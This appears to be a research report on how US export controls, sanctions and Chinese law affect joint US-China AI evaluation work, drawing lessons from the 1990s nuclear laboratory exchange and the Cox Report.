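Sending a program to an organisation on the Entity List, a supplement to part 744, generally requires a licence, even if it is an EAR99 program that could otherwise go to China freely. Reuters' *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers from US-sanctioned entities* (2026) reports that hundreds of Chinese universities and companies are cut off from advanced US technology. The listing of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence is the clearest problem for joint testing because the academy hosts meetings. Huawei, which makes AI chips, is also on the list.

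In September 2025 BIS extended the licence requirement to companies at least half owned by listed ones. Under that rule, an American tester would have to check who owns a Chinese testing company as well as whether the company itself is on the list. BIS soon suspended the rule for a year and scheduled its return for 10 November 2026, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *One-Year Suspension Of End-User Controls For Affiliates Of Listed Entities* (2025).

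The list restricts the transfer of items that the regulations cover. The regulations don't cover published information, so as written, a listing doesn't stop anyone from sharing it.

### Writing a benchmark in the open

Suppose an American university and the Beijing Academy jointly write the test of 100 questions about common false beliefs, and plan to publish all the questions, answers and scoring code on a public website. This is among the clearest cases of what export law allows. Section 734.7 expressly mentions datasets and foreign co-authors, so the two teams can also exchange drafts before publication.

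A university may still refuse work that the regulations allow, so their text is a poor predictor of what American academics will be able to do. The University of South Florida's *Resources for SRAs*, a guide for its research administrators, says that the fundamental research exclusion doesn't cover collaborations with listed parties. §734.8 contains no such exception. The guide may be referring to equipment, or to stricter sanctions lists that restrict most dealings with a party. It may also just be cautious, since wrongly approving a project may lead to a federal investigation, which is worse for a university than losing a paper.

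Restricting access to part of a benchmark can also take that part outside the exclusions. Under a note to §734.8, once researchers decide to restrict material, it becomes subject to the regulations if it is otherwise within their scope. If a team publishes 80 questions and keeps 20 private, the 80 are excluded from the regulations, but the 20 must be assessed separately. The same problem arises with a dataset that only approved researchers may download, and that they may not pass on, because material counts as published only if people can share it further. Questions about dangerous subjects are commonly released this way.

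Funding conditions can also remove the exclusion. Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory, advises its staff that the exclusion applies only if they have accepted no limits on publication and no citizenship-based limits on who may join the team. Research security rules often impose such limits. A sponsor that keeps Chinese citizens off a project may therefore remove the exclusion for everyone else, and the team would then have to check whether it can show its source code to a colleague from India. The regulations are slightly more lenient for research funded by the US government. Its results qualify for the exclusion once the researchers have met the government's security conditions and are free to publish.

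Government scientists have somewhat more freedom, because §734.8 allows a federal agency or federally funded research centre to review their work before publication without the work losing the fundamental research exclusion. CAISI or a national laboratory could therefore check a joint paper for sensitive content and still treat the research as fundamental, provided it actually intended to publish.

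### Sending private tasks to a listed institute

The law is stricter if the Beijing Academy asks for the unpublished tasks in the cyberattack test. The tasks are working programs, so they are software. If Americans wrote them and intend to keep them secret, neither exclusion applies, and sending them to a listed institute needs a licence, even though EAR99 software like this usually doesn't need one for other recipients.

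If a Chinese university isn't listed, whether joint work with it needs a licence depends on what the tasks contain. An ordinary simulation might not need one. A simulation with encryption software needs more care because, under §734.7, some published encryption software is still subject to the regulations unless it meets further conditions.

It is less settled whether plain questions count as technology in the legal sense. A question about whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis almost certainly doesn't, but a set of questions about growing a dangerous virus might, particularly if it comes with the answer key. It is unclear at what point a question becomes information that somebody needs to make something. A tester can ask BIS for an advisory opinion under §734.6, but that means going to the licensing authority before the exchange has started.

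It is also unclear when test questions begin to qualify as fundamental research. Test writers often publish a question set when they retire it. Suppose an American team shares its tasks with a Chinese partner now and plans to release them in two years, after both have finished using them. The test in §734.8 is whether the researchers intend to publish and are free to do so, and there is no deadline. A lawyer could argue that the tasks therefore qualify from the first day. A lawyer could also argue that the team has restricted the tasks for two years and that, under a note to the same section, restricted results qualify only after the restrictions end. The second reading seems safer.

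For tests about weapons, export controls can apply to what people do as well as to the items they share. §734.5 covers certain activities of Americans, wherever they are, that relate to the spread of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and missiles, or to some military intelligence uses. An American who helps a partner with military ties design a bioweapons test may therefore fall under this rule even if every document involved is public.

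British and other European testers have more freedom under the American rules. If the UK's AI Security Institute writes its own tasks in London, US law doesn't cover them unless they contain enough controlled American material. For software bound for China, the usual threshold is 25% of its value, with several exceptions. Britain also has its own export rules. A component from CAISI remains under the American rules when someone sends it on separately, so a British institute that tests jointly with the Americans and separately with the Chinese would have to keep track of who wrote each component.

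### The exception for standards

Standards are technical documents that set common rules for products or procedures, and companies from rival countries often write them together. Without special treatment for this work, an American engineer who explained an unpublished detail in front of someone from a listed company would have released technology to that company, perhaps without a licence. The safe course would be to say nothing, or to stay away and let others write the standard.

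Under §734.10, the current version of which dates from 2024, technology or software released for a "standards-related activity" falls outside BIS's export regulations if it meets two conditions. The material must be of low sensitivity, which mostly means EAR99 items and items that BIS controls only for anti-terrorism reasons, with some additions for encryption and space technology. The standard must also be public, or the people writing it must intend to publish it.

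A joint testing procedure could fit well within the section's definition of a standard. The definition covers any document that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics "for common and repeated use", including procedures for checking that a product conforms. A written method for scoring refusals, or for reporting how many attempts a model got, seems to qualify. The definition doesn't require a formal standards body. Americans could probably discuss such a method with the Beijing Academy and disclose some unpublished EAR99 material in the process.

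This is a reading of the text, and a cautious lawyer might want BIS to confirm it. Calling a whole exchange of cyberattack tasks "standards work" would stretch the rule, because the release has to be for the standard, and a written procedure doesn't require a finished set of secret tasks. For the low-risk protocols that Bucknall and colleagues favour, though, the law seems to be less of an obstacle than people might expect from the words "Entity List".

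### Access to an unreleased model

Asking whether a Chinese partner may have "access" to a model bundles together things that the rules treat differently:

| What the partner gets | Position under the export rules | How settled it is |
|---|---|---|
| Weights that anyone can download | Published, so apparently outside the rules | Fairly settled |
| A copy of unreleased weights | An export if they leave the country | A listed partner almost certainly needs a licence; others are uncertain |
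| Source code | An export, or a deemed export if the partner reads it in the United States | Settled that the rules apply; the need for a licence depends on the code |
| Answers from a model on the developer's computers | No obvious transfer of weights or code | Unsettled since June 2026 |

In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule created a specific control on advanced model weights, but BIS announced in May that it wouldn't enforce the rule, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. BIS formally rescinded it in November 2026. The general rules still apply, and an American developer that gave its secret weights to a listed institute would be taking a very large legal risk as well as a commercial one. It is less clear whether the developer would need a licence to give them to an unlisted Chinese university, and developers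 are unlikely to test the question.

A tester rarely needs the weights. Usually the model stays on the developer's machines, and the tester types questions and reads the answers. Before 2026 there was a reasonable argument that this involved no export. Section 734.15 describes a release as something that reveals technology or source code, and a chatbot's answer to an ordinary question reveals neither. BIS had also advised that a company renting out computing capacity isn't shipping or transmitting anything covered by the regulations to the user.

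Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that on 12 June 2026 the government ordered the company to suspend all access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by any foreign national, including foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic responded by switching both models off for every customer. According to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the order was the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

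The two shared an underlying model, but Fable had extra safeguards for general release. The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way around those safeguards. Gold (2026) reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that researchers at Amazon had found it. Anthropic thought the jailbreak was minor and said that other public models had similar weaknesses. According to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*, Anthropic also complained that it had received only "verbal evidence" of the problem.

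The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter seen by Reuters that the two models no longer needed special export licences, according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026). Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards and releases for these and future models. Access to Mythos didn't go back to normal at once. Anthropic said in a statement published by MLex (2026) that the model was cleared for US organisations, and that the company would coordinate with the government before giving access to more partners, including foreign ones.

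The suspension lasted 18 days, which was too short to settle whether an answer on a screen counts as an export, but it showed how quickly the government can stop a test. The order applied to people based on their nationality, whether or not they had any link with a foreign state, so it would have excluded a British tester as well as a Chinese one. An American institute that employed foreign scientists would have lost part of its team. A joint test that takes two years to negotiate could end within hours, and its planners could guard against this only by choosing models that nobody considers dangerous.

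Gold reports that the White House asked OpenAI to restrict its GPT-5.6 model to a few approved partners, and that OpenAI complied although it disliked the arrangement. After that, a developer that wants to let Chinese scientists test an unreleased model will presumably ask the US government first, whether or not the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) require it.

### Chips and rented computing power

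Tests also need computers, and in November 2026 BIS restricted remote use of American chips. Chinese companies couldn't lawfully buy the most advanced ones, but many had been renting time on them in places such as Malaysia. An interim rule, released on 16 November and issued on the 19th, added §744.24 to stop this. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to a company based in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

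The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the measure BIS uses for chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's calculation that this equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. Each chip counts for roughly 16,000 units. A Chinese institute that rented eight of them in Singapore to run a question set would use about 128,000 units, or about 1% of the limit. Even a compute-heavy agent evaluation should be well below the limit.

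The rule could still hinder joint testing. Suppliers have to find out whether a data centre's customers have Chinese owners, and the law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns that if the data centre refuses to say, the supplier is presumed to know of a forbidden use. A cautious operator may decide that a small Chinese customer isn't worth the paperwork. The rule also extends beyond the direct customer. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says that it covers remote computing used to train models for Chinese entities or to supply models to them. It might therefore apply to a large Western company that serves Chinese users from a foreign data centre, but probably not to a single test for a Chinese institute.

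BIS may not have the authority to impose all of these restrictions. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had called for a new statute on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one, but then issued the rule without it. The rule also departs from earlier advice that the regulations don't cover providing computing capacity. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), BIS now maintains that renting advanced AI chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, a position that surprised many people who had been renting them out.

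Another problem arises if the Chinese partner supplies the hardware. In May 2025 guidance, BIS warned that using advanced Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascend series, "risks violating" the regulations, according to Mondaq. It advised users to confirm first that the supplier had all the necessary US permissions. Suppose a US and a Chinese institute want to compare their procedures on an open-weight model, and the Chinese side offers time on its Ascend machines. The American who logs in may have a legal problem even though the questions and the model are public. The simplest solution is for each side to run the test on its own computers and exchange the answers.

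### Sanctions and the NeurIPS dispute

The US Treasury runs sanctions, separate from export rules, that can limit dealings with a person or organisation even when no controlled technology changes hands. The difference became important in March 2026 at NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, run by a foundation in California.

The NeurIPS handbook for authors said the conference couldn't accept papers from anyone on the US Treasury's main sanctions list, known as the Specially Designated Nationals list, or from people affiliated with them. Global Times' *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy* (2026), from a Chinese state newspaper, counts 873 Chinese entities on that list. Reuters described the ban as covering Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, both targets of US trade restrictions.

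The China Computer Federation condemned the clause on 25 March and asked Chinese researchers to stop submitting papers to NeurIPS and reviewing for it. Two other scientific societies protested the next day. On 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology, the country's largest federation of scientists and engineers, said it would no longer pay for members to attend and wouldn't count papers accepted at NeurIPS in 2026 as representative work in its evaluations. The conference apologised the same day. It blamed a misunderstanding with its lawyers, corrected a link and said it welcomed submissions from "all compliant institutions and individuals".

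The corrected link suggests that the original one led to a wider list than the rule required. This would explain why companies like Huawei seemed to be affected, but this isn't stated directly in the accounts. Export law can't have been the reason for turning the papers away, because §734.7 treats a submission to an open conference as publication, and a paper sent from Shenzhen isn't an American export. The apology doesn't define "compliant", so a researcher at a sanctioned institute still can't be sure that the conference will consider their paper.

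The episode suggests that unclear rules can disrupt joint testing even when the work is legal. The foundation had good reason to want Chinese papers, but it went further than the rules required, and within days Chinese associations told their members to stay away. A benchmark written jointly by American and Chinese researchers for that conference would have been legal throughout, but its Chinese authors would have lost travel money and credit for the work.

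### Limits on the Chinese side

Complying with US rules does not excuse anyone from foreign law (EAR §734.12), and China has its own laws on data security, state secrets, counter-espionage and technology exports. A Chinese institute would have to check the same exchange against all of these, and the sensitive parts may well be different. An American lawyer will worry about the attack tools in a cyber test, while a Chinese lawyer may worry more about a log of real incidents, or about a question set that reveals which failures the authorities fear.

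The boycott shows a less formal kind of control. The associations used travel money and professional credit to discourage researchers from submitting papers to NeurIPS, without making it illegal. That can be enough to sway a young scientist who needs both. Foreign partners also have trouble predicting such pressure, because no licensing office will tell them in advance whether a project is acceptable.

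Chinese authorities can also stop people from leaving the country. Reuters mentions reports that they barred two executives of Manus, a startup that makes AI agents, from going abroad while regulators reviewed Meta's 2 billion dollar purchase of the company. This gives senior staff at Chinese AI companies, whose consent a joint test of an unreleased Chinese model would need, a reason to be wary of conspicuous foreign ties. Because the dispute was about an investment, it is little evidence of how the authorities would treat a scientist travelling to a workshop on test methods.

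## Earlier US-China scientific projects and how they fared

The best documented of the earlier US-China projects collapsed even though it was legal and both governments had approved it. In the 1990s, the laboratories that design the two countries' nuclear weapons worked together on arms control and on protecting nuclear material from theft. The work stopped in 1999, after a committee of the US Congress accused China of stealing warhead designs, and it never properly resumed.

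Most of what outsiders know about the exchange comes from people who took part. The fullest account is *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026) by Siegfried Hecker, who from 1986 to 1997 ran Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the United States developed its first atomic bombs. Hecker defends the cooperation as the right course and blames Congress and the press for its end. He is hardly neutral, since his laboratory was one of those that investigators suspected of losing the secrets. *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle, 1998) is a useful check on his account. Prindle managed the China projects at Sandia, another weapons laboratory, and wrote before the scandal, so she had no collapse to explain.

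### Visits before the formal exchange

Chinese scientists began touring American national laboratories in the 1970s. Los Alamos showed them basic physics and energy research and kept them away from classified work. By the late 1980s, Chinese physicists were among the roughly 1,000 outside researchers who used the Los Alamos particle accelerator each year. In 1984 the Americans also began training Chinese specialists in safeguards, the measurements and records that show whether anyone has diverted nuclear material to weapons. Five of them had finished long stays at American laboratories by mid-1994. According to Hecker, they laid the foundation of China's safeguards system, starting with the country's two nuclear power plants.

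Americans also visited China, some of them with an interest in gathering intelligence. Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, toured the Chinese nuclear test site at Lop Nur in the early 1980s. He told his hosts that he was interested in geology and took home rock samples for Los Alamos to analyse, because his former colleagues wanted to know how the ground there carried the shock of an explosion. Five Americans visited Lop Nur in 1990, three of whom had ties to American intelligence analysis. The Chinese knew that only the other two were full weapons scientists, but let all five in. In 1994 a Chinese delegation asked to see the Nevada test site in return, and the US Department of Energy, which oversees the weapons laboratories, refused. So before the formal exchange began, the Americans had probably seen more of China's weapons programme than the Chinese had seen of theirs.

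Hecker first went to China in March 1994. The Soviet Union had recently broken up, and he wanted to know whether China's nuclear material was as poorly guarded as some of Russia's. At one institute in Beijing he found safety and security practices that were "lax or non-existent". Later that year he recommended cooperation on basic research, turning defence work to civilian uses, preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, and making the weapons safer.

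The State Department approved a narrower program and in July 1994 asked the Energy Department to start exchanges between the weapons laboratories. These were limited at first to arms control and nonproliferation, but other topics could be added case by case.

### What the laboratories shared

The main Chinese partner was the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons. The China Institute of Atomic Energy, which does civilian research, also took part. Workshops began in 1996 and joint projects in 1997.

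The largest project was a demonstration near Beijing in the summer of 1998. It showed how to protect nuclear material in a vault, using barriers and sensors to keep thieves out, rules about who may move the material, and regular measurements to check that none is missing. The Chinese supplied the room, real nuclear material and the instruments that measure it without opening or damaging it. The Americans supplied sensors, a computer that displayed entries and alarms, and accounting software. Scientists from both sides had drawn up the specifications together, and the project did not require anyone to discuss warheads. Chinese officials and nuclear industry managers came to see how the parts worked as one system.

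A smaller project comes closer to an AI test. When a monitoring station picks up radioactive particles, scientists can use a model of the atmosphere to work backwards and estimate what was released and where. In June 1997, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore (the third American weapons laboratory) and a Beijing institute of the weapons academy began to compare their methods for doing this. They planned to test the methods in parallel on a shared set of sample problems over two years, with data from the Chinese weather service. The exchange was over by mid-1999, when the two years would have ended.

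The partners also drafted a glossary of terms for protecting nuclear material, and in August 1997 the Americans gave a workshop on how weapons scientists help a government decide which exports to control. Eighteen people from the academy travelled 28 hours to attend. One of them said afterwards that the academy's scientists knew which technologies were critical and that "the government has to listen to us." China issued new rules on nuclear exports the same week, and people at the academy were now asking to help apply them.

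Chinese scientists turned down one American proposal to record ground vibrations from mining in both countries so that analysts could tell mine blasts from secret nuclear tests. The weapons academy said this was outside its remit. The institute that had run China's nuclear tests feared revealing how powerful those tests had been. Foreign stations had recorded the tests, but analysts also needed to know how well the local rock carried vibrations to calculate the explosive yields. Data on mine blasts could provide that information.

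AI testers could run into the same problem. Suppose a laboratory publishes its models' scores on a harmless test and withholds their scores on a dangerous one. The public scores reveal nothing about the secret ones by themselves, but a partner who learns how the two are related can estimate the secret score of every model the laboratory has already released.

### The controls and their cost

A group of officials from six US government bodies, including the Defense Department and the National Security Council, gave the American scientists policy guidance and reviewed the results. Government officials did not join the exchanges, and the United States sent no money to China. On the Chinese side, a committee of scientists from the weapons academy approved every interaction, and until 1998 a military commission had the final say. As of June 1998 the commission had not allowed the nuclear testing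 institute to join any project.

Hecker thought the American controls were stifling. The laboratories could not follow up the scientific subjects he had discussed in China, and they lost touch with many of the weapons scientists they had got to know. The Energy Department also brought in more of its laboratories, which may have added expertise but did not help the personal ties. A looser programme might have taught both sides more, but it might also have been much harder to defend. When the scandal came, the exchange's defenders could point to the restrictions.

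China learned practical ways to guard and count its nuclear material. This also made the United States somewhat safer, since uranium stolen in China could end up anywhere, and the work gave it a view into a very closed organisation. Prindle reports that the US embassy valued the export workshop as the "only inroad" into the military side of China's nuclear work. Neither she nor Hecker tries to quantify these gains.

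In the first week of October 1994 Hecker led a group to the academy's headquarters in Mianyang, where the hosts were frank and even willing to talk about Tiananmen Square. That same week, without Hecker's knowledge, the academy set off a nuclear test at Lop Nur. The Harvard researcher Hui Zhang, in a 2025 book, describes the test as a step towards lighter, more advanced warheads. The Chinese had told the Americans in general terms that they wanted to carry out a few more tests, so this was hardly a deception. But in a week of friendly technical conversation, the Americans did not learn the most important thing their hosts were doing. This makes Sheehan's hope that experienced officials can judge in conversation how seriously China takes a risk look a little optimistic.

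### The Cox Report

The House of Representatives set up the committee in 1998, under the Republican Christopher Cox, originally to investigate critics' suspicions that two American companies, Loral and Hughes, had helped China improve its missiles when they launched satellites on Chinese rockets. In October the committee widened its inquiry to the weapons laboratories. Three years earlier, a Chinese informant had walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with evidence that China held details of seven American warheads, including the W88, which is carried on submarine-launched missiles.

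The committee finished its classified report in January 1999, and the press reported on it well before the findings were public. Disarmament Diplomacy's *China Nuclear Spying Allegations* (1999) dates the public version to 25 May. Its overview opens by claiming that China had stolen American design information. The committee concluded that the stolen information covered the most advanced American thermonuclear weapons and could help China build its next missiles.

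Besides the accusation that China had obtained warhead secrets, the committee suggested that weapons scientists from the two countries had met without control during the laboratory exchange. A Livermore report, *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program* (1999), objects to this suggestion and replies that elaborate controls had applied from the beginning.

The first accusation was partly right. In April 1999, a government panel led by Admiral David Jeremiah reviewed the evidence on behalf of the head of the CIA. According to Hecker's summary, the panel found that China had obtained classified information through espionage, including basic design information on the W88, and that this had probably sped up its later work. But the panel thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones, and it saw no effect yet on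 China's deployed missiles. It also recommended a separate study of the value of scientific contacts, since they might improve safety and slow the spread of weapons.

A Stanford group went much further. In *The Cox Committee Report*, Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues (1999) examined the committee's claims on Chinese policy, nuclear weapons, missiles and the exchange in separate chapters. According to Stanford Magazine's *On Chinese Spying, They Beg to Differ*, they found no credible evidence of theft of missile technology and pointed out that the committee had no nuclear weapons experts. They also found errors about particular warheads. In a separate article, *Assessing the Cost vs. Benefit Of U.S.-Chinese Scientific Cooperation*, Panofsky complained that the committee had counted the losses from scientific contact without weighing them against the benefits. The American Institute of Physics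 (1999) found that both the newspapers and the committee tended to exaggerate China's nuclear abilities.

Some of these critics had a stake in the matter. Marco Di Capua, a physicist at Livermore, wrote the chapter on the exchange, and its title is almost the same as that of the Livermore report, so the two probably shouldn't count as separate defences. Panofsky had helped rebuild scientific ties with China in the 1970s. The committee's five Republicans and four Democrats adopted its report unanimously, so it was less partisan than its reputation. The Jeremiah panel is the best guide here because its findings were uncomfortable for everyone. It found that spying had occurred and had mattered somewhat, but it did not propose ending scientific contact.

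None of these accounts traces a stolen secret to the exchange. The informant appeared in 1995, and the workshops didn't start until 1996, so the secrets he revealed cannot have leaked through them. They could still have leaked during the visits of the previous 17 years. The government fined Loral $14 million and Hughes $32 million for breaking export rules, but those cases arose from commercial launches, in which the companies wanted their satellites to reach orbit.

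### What China may have learned without stealing anything

Hecker thinks that China mostly wanted to learn from the laboratories how American science worked, including how a weapons laboratory draws on universities, tests its computer codes against experiments, and attracts young people. He argues that knowing how to run such a place stays useful after facts about a particular warhead have gone out of date. China has since rebuilt its weapons academy along American lines. The academy now employs about 23,000 people and has its own graduate school, which had 1,266 students in 2021.

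He offers this as a correction to people who think that China succeeded by stealing. A sceptic could read it as the best argument against the exchange. If the valuable knowledge was about organisation, then classification rules were protecting the wrong information, and a visitor could have learned what mattered lawfully over a few dinners. But most of this learning seems to have come through other routes, so four years of workshops on locks and export forms can have added only a little. Chinese students studied at American universities in large numbers, some scientists returned home after careers in the United States, and open publications described the American approach to maintaining weapons without test explosions.

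AI testing also involves this kind of knowledge. An experienced tester knows which surprising results are probably bugs, when to stop trying new prompts, and how to tell a model that can't do a task from one that stopped too soon. Little of this is secret, and a foreign partner would pick up much of it in any serious joint project. That would make the partner better at testing, which is the project's purpose, and perhaps also somewhat better at building models.

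China's weapons academy also began working with Russian weapons institutes in 1992. In 1993 a Russian group went to Mianyang for experiments with sensors that measure very high pressures, which are useful in weapons development. Hecker found signs that this cooperation was continuing in 2020. The Americans had restricted themselves to security and arms control, whereas the Russians worked on science close to the weapons, so ending the American exchange cut off the relationship less closely tied to weapons work.

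### Two conditions for starting again

After the scandal, US agencies and Congress discouraged contact, and China cut its ties with the Energy Department's laboratories for several years. Relations between the governments then improved, and in January 2004 Hecker met Hu Side, a former head of the weapons academy, who supported resuming the cooperation. An American official had already written to propose this. But General Qian Shaojun, who led China's nuclear weapons research, wanted a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and had benefited both sides.

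The Bush administration could agree on the word "legal" but not on "beneficial". Linton Brooks, the official who had written the first letter, tried several times in 2005 and 2006 to get agreement, then told Hecker that the Chinese would have to get over it.

Qian's demand is understandable given what the scandal had done in China. Chinese media repeated the American claims, and people believed them. The scientists who had built the country's bombs were proud of having done it without foreign help, but even their friends and relatives thought they had copied from the Americans. The government held a gala and gave them medals. In a letter, Washington would have said publicly that the Americans had gained something too.

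Barack Obama said as a candidate that he supported resuming the exchanges, but his administration didn't write the letter either. Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014) reports that Hui Zhang was still calling for them to restart, beginning with less sensitive work, by which time they had been over for nearly four times as long as they had lasted.

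### The work that carried on

Cooperation on protecting nuclear material resumed through the civilian institute. In May 2005 Los Alamos led another demonstration there, on much the same subject as the one in 1998. The Chinese told the Americans not to use the term "lab-to-lab".

Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, the United States and China secured radioactive material that terrorists might have used in a crude bomb. They improved physical protection at 11 facilities, which together held 7 million curies of radioactive material, and removed thousands of radiation sources from 13 sites. This is the clearest measurable gain from any of the earlier projects. The deadline must have helped, since neither government wanted an attack at the Games.

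In 2011 the United States and China agreed to set up a nuclear security training centre outside Beijing, which opened in 2016. Hecker believes the centre's methods also reached the weapons academy through the civilian institute, but he cannot be sure because direct contact with the academy had ended. He mentions no leak from the civilian work.

After the scandal, much as in the 1990s, Americans showed Chinese specialists how to lock up and count nuclear material. The main difference was that the partner was now a civilian institute instead of the weapons academy. The partner's identity and the project's label seem to have affected a project's survival more than the sensitivity of the information, which was about the same in both cases.

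Hecker moved to Stanford University in 2005. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes a Stanford programme that ran from 2014 to 2020 on reducing the dangers of nuclear and radioactive material. Most of the Chinese analysts came from the weapons academy's Beijing institute, and specialists from Sandia took part. People from the two weapons complexes could therefore meet at workshops run by an American university when their employers could not run one together. They practised methods for analysing terrorist scenarios, and the Chinese side came to take more seriously a threat it had first dismissed as a foreign problem. The workshops took place in Beijing because China had tightened its limits on foreign travel after 2013. The pandemic then interrupted them.

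Politics has affected even the civilian work. NTI (2026), an American group that works to reduce nuclear dangers, reports that rivalry between the two countries has derailed official engagement on nuclear security. Experts still met unofficially at the training centre in July 2026, ten years after it opened.

### Locks on nuclear weapons

The United States had shared safety technology with a rival before. In the early 1960s it gave the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, electronic locks that stop anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without the right code. Bucknall and colleagues say this was possible because both countries plainly gained from preventing an unauthorised explosion, and because the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapon worked.

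China asked for the same help during Agnew's visit to Lop Nur. He carried the request to Washington, where Energy Department officials refused it, saying the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbade such help. Agnew thought this very short-sighted. By 1994 Los Alamos suspected that China had got help with locks from Russia. If so, the refusal lost the United States some goodwill and may have left Chinese weapons less secure for a decade.

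Other safety features are much harder to share. A weapon is "one-point safe" if an accident that sets off its explosive at any single point produces no significant nuclear yield. Los Alamos concluded that Chinese warheads probably lacked this feature and that they still used explosives that could go off in an accident. Their safety depended on careful handling. One side can describe a lock on its own, but one-point safety comes from the warhead's design, so explaining how to achieve it means discussing that design. This is roughly why the Chinese interest in weapons safety came to nothing, although Hecker wanted to take it up and the danger was real.

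The same distinction may help with AI. A rule that two people must approve each use of a dangerous model is like a lock, because anyone can adopt it without learning how the model works. A training method that makes a model refuse dangerous requests is more like one-point safety. Tests fall in between. A procedure for reporting results is separable from the model being tested, but an elicitation method that took months of work on a particular model is much harder to separate from it.

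RAND also concludes from the locks that experts who already know each other can make later cooperation possible. The Chinese case supports this only in part. Hecker got his 2004 meeting with Hu through existing relationships, which later brought participants to the Stanford workshops, but those relationships were not enough to secure one sentence in an official letter.

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union also jointly tested ways to verify nuclear agreements. Bucknall and colleagues note that this work, the Joint Verification Experiment, helped arms control. The two countries were near equals. The Soviet Union had carried out 715 nuclear tests and the United States 1,054, while China had carried out only 45 or 46 when it stopped in 1996. Hecker concedes that China therefore had more to learn from any exchange than Russia did. In AI, a partner with nearly equal abilities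 has less to gain from a leak but also needs less help.

### How far the nuclear cases apply to AI

Weapons scientists from rival states ran a joint demonstration with real nuclear material, and no public evidence shows that they lost a secret in doing so. These few cases show that such projects can succeed, but not how often they do, because projects that fail quietly tend not to be written up at length. It is also hard to say what would have happened without these projects. China might have secured its radioactive material before the Olympics anyway, though perhaps more slowly.

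Ownership is one large difference between the nuclear exchange and joint AI testing. The American nuclear laboratories belong to the government, so a letter from the State Department could start the exchange. A joint test of an unreleased AI model would need the agreement of companies that have customers, competitors and shareholders to consider. Loral and Hughes are a warning that commercial partners' reasons for solving a technical problem together don't always match what export officials want.

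Joint AI tests would also have to be arranged faster. Four years passed between the State Department's request and the demonstration in the vault. That delay did little harm because uranium behaved the same way in 1998 as in 1994, but an AI test that took four years to arrange would be aimed at models no longer in use. Joint work on AI would have to focus on methods that stay useful for years, such as how to report uncertainty or check whether a model has seen the test questions, or get advance approval for a whole series of tests.

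Software is also easy to copy. The American sensors in Beijing were physical objects that somebody could count, and the nuclear material never left its vault. A partner who receives a set of attack tasks can keep it forever and pass it on, and no inspection will prove that every copy is gone. Mistakes are therefore harder to undo than they were in the vault. One advantage of easy copying is that both sides can hold exactly the same open-weight model, whereas the scientists who compared atmospheric models had to settle for sample problems.

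Moving the nuclear work to a civilian institute saved it, but that solution may be harder to copy for AI testing. China had one body that designed warheads and another that worked on reactors, but Shanghai AI Laboratory both tests models and tries to improve Chinese AI. American developers also test the models they build. The closest equivalent to the civilian institute is probably a university group that studies measurement and does not train large models.

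Political protection matters as much as secrecy. Prindle wrote in 1998 that the exchange had produced a unique understanding of China's nuclear complex, and that one challenge was communicating it within the United States. A year later, the exchange had few supporters in Congress when it needed them. Its defenders published their account of the controls in September and December 1999, months after the accusations had ended the work. An AI project could do better fairly easily, since computers can log every file the partners exchange. Both governments would need to have that log, and to have read some of it, before anyone made an accusation.

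## Espionage cases and the routes by which information leaked

No public account traces a stolen secret to the nuclear laboratories' exchange, but that was a single project. Since 2018, American prosecutors have built a much larger record of cases involving China. In the best documented case, an employee copied his employer's files. Investigators also scrutinized university scientists with Chinese ties, and the resulting charges mostly concerned undeclared posts and money. Most recently, Chinese companies have been accused of training their models on the answers of American models.

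### The China Initiative

The Justice Department started the China Initiative in 2018 to coordinate its response to spying, theft and other hostile acts by the Chinese government. The programme covered very different offences. Olsen (2022), in *Countering Nation-State Threats*, a speech he gave as assistant attorney general for national security, said the department had in recent years prosecuted four espionage cases involving China that targeted government and military secrets. He said Chinese agents had also stolen from companies, taking anything from semiconductor technology to seeds developed for pharmaceutical use. Other cases concerned professors who had allegedly hidden a Chinese post or grant from an American funding agency.

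The Justice Department kept an online list of cases, but it is a poor basis for a count because officials edited it. In late 2021 APA Justice, an Asian American advocacy group, complained in *Watch Out for Unexplained Changes in the DOJ Online Report* that the department had removed cases that ended in acquittal or dismissal, without explanation. The group listed 24 cases against academics or government scientists, nine of which had ended in acquittal or dismissal. Some of the other 15 were still open, so that figure is not a count of convictions.

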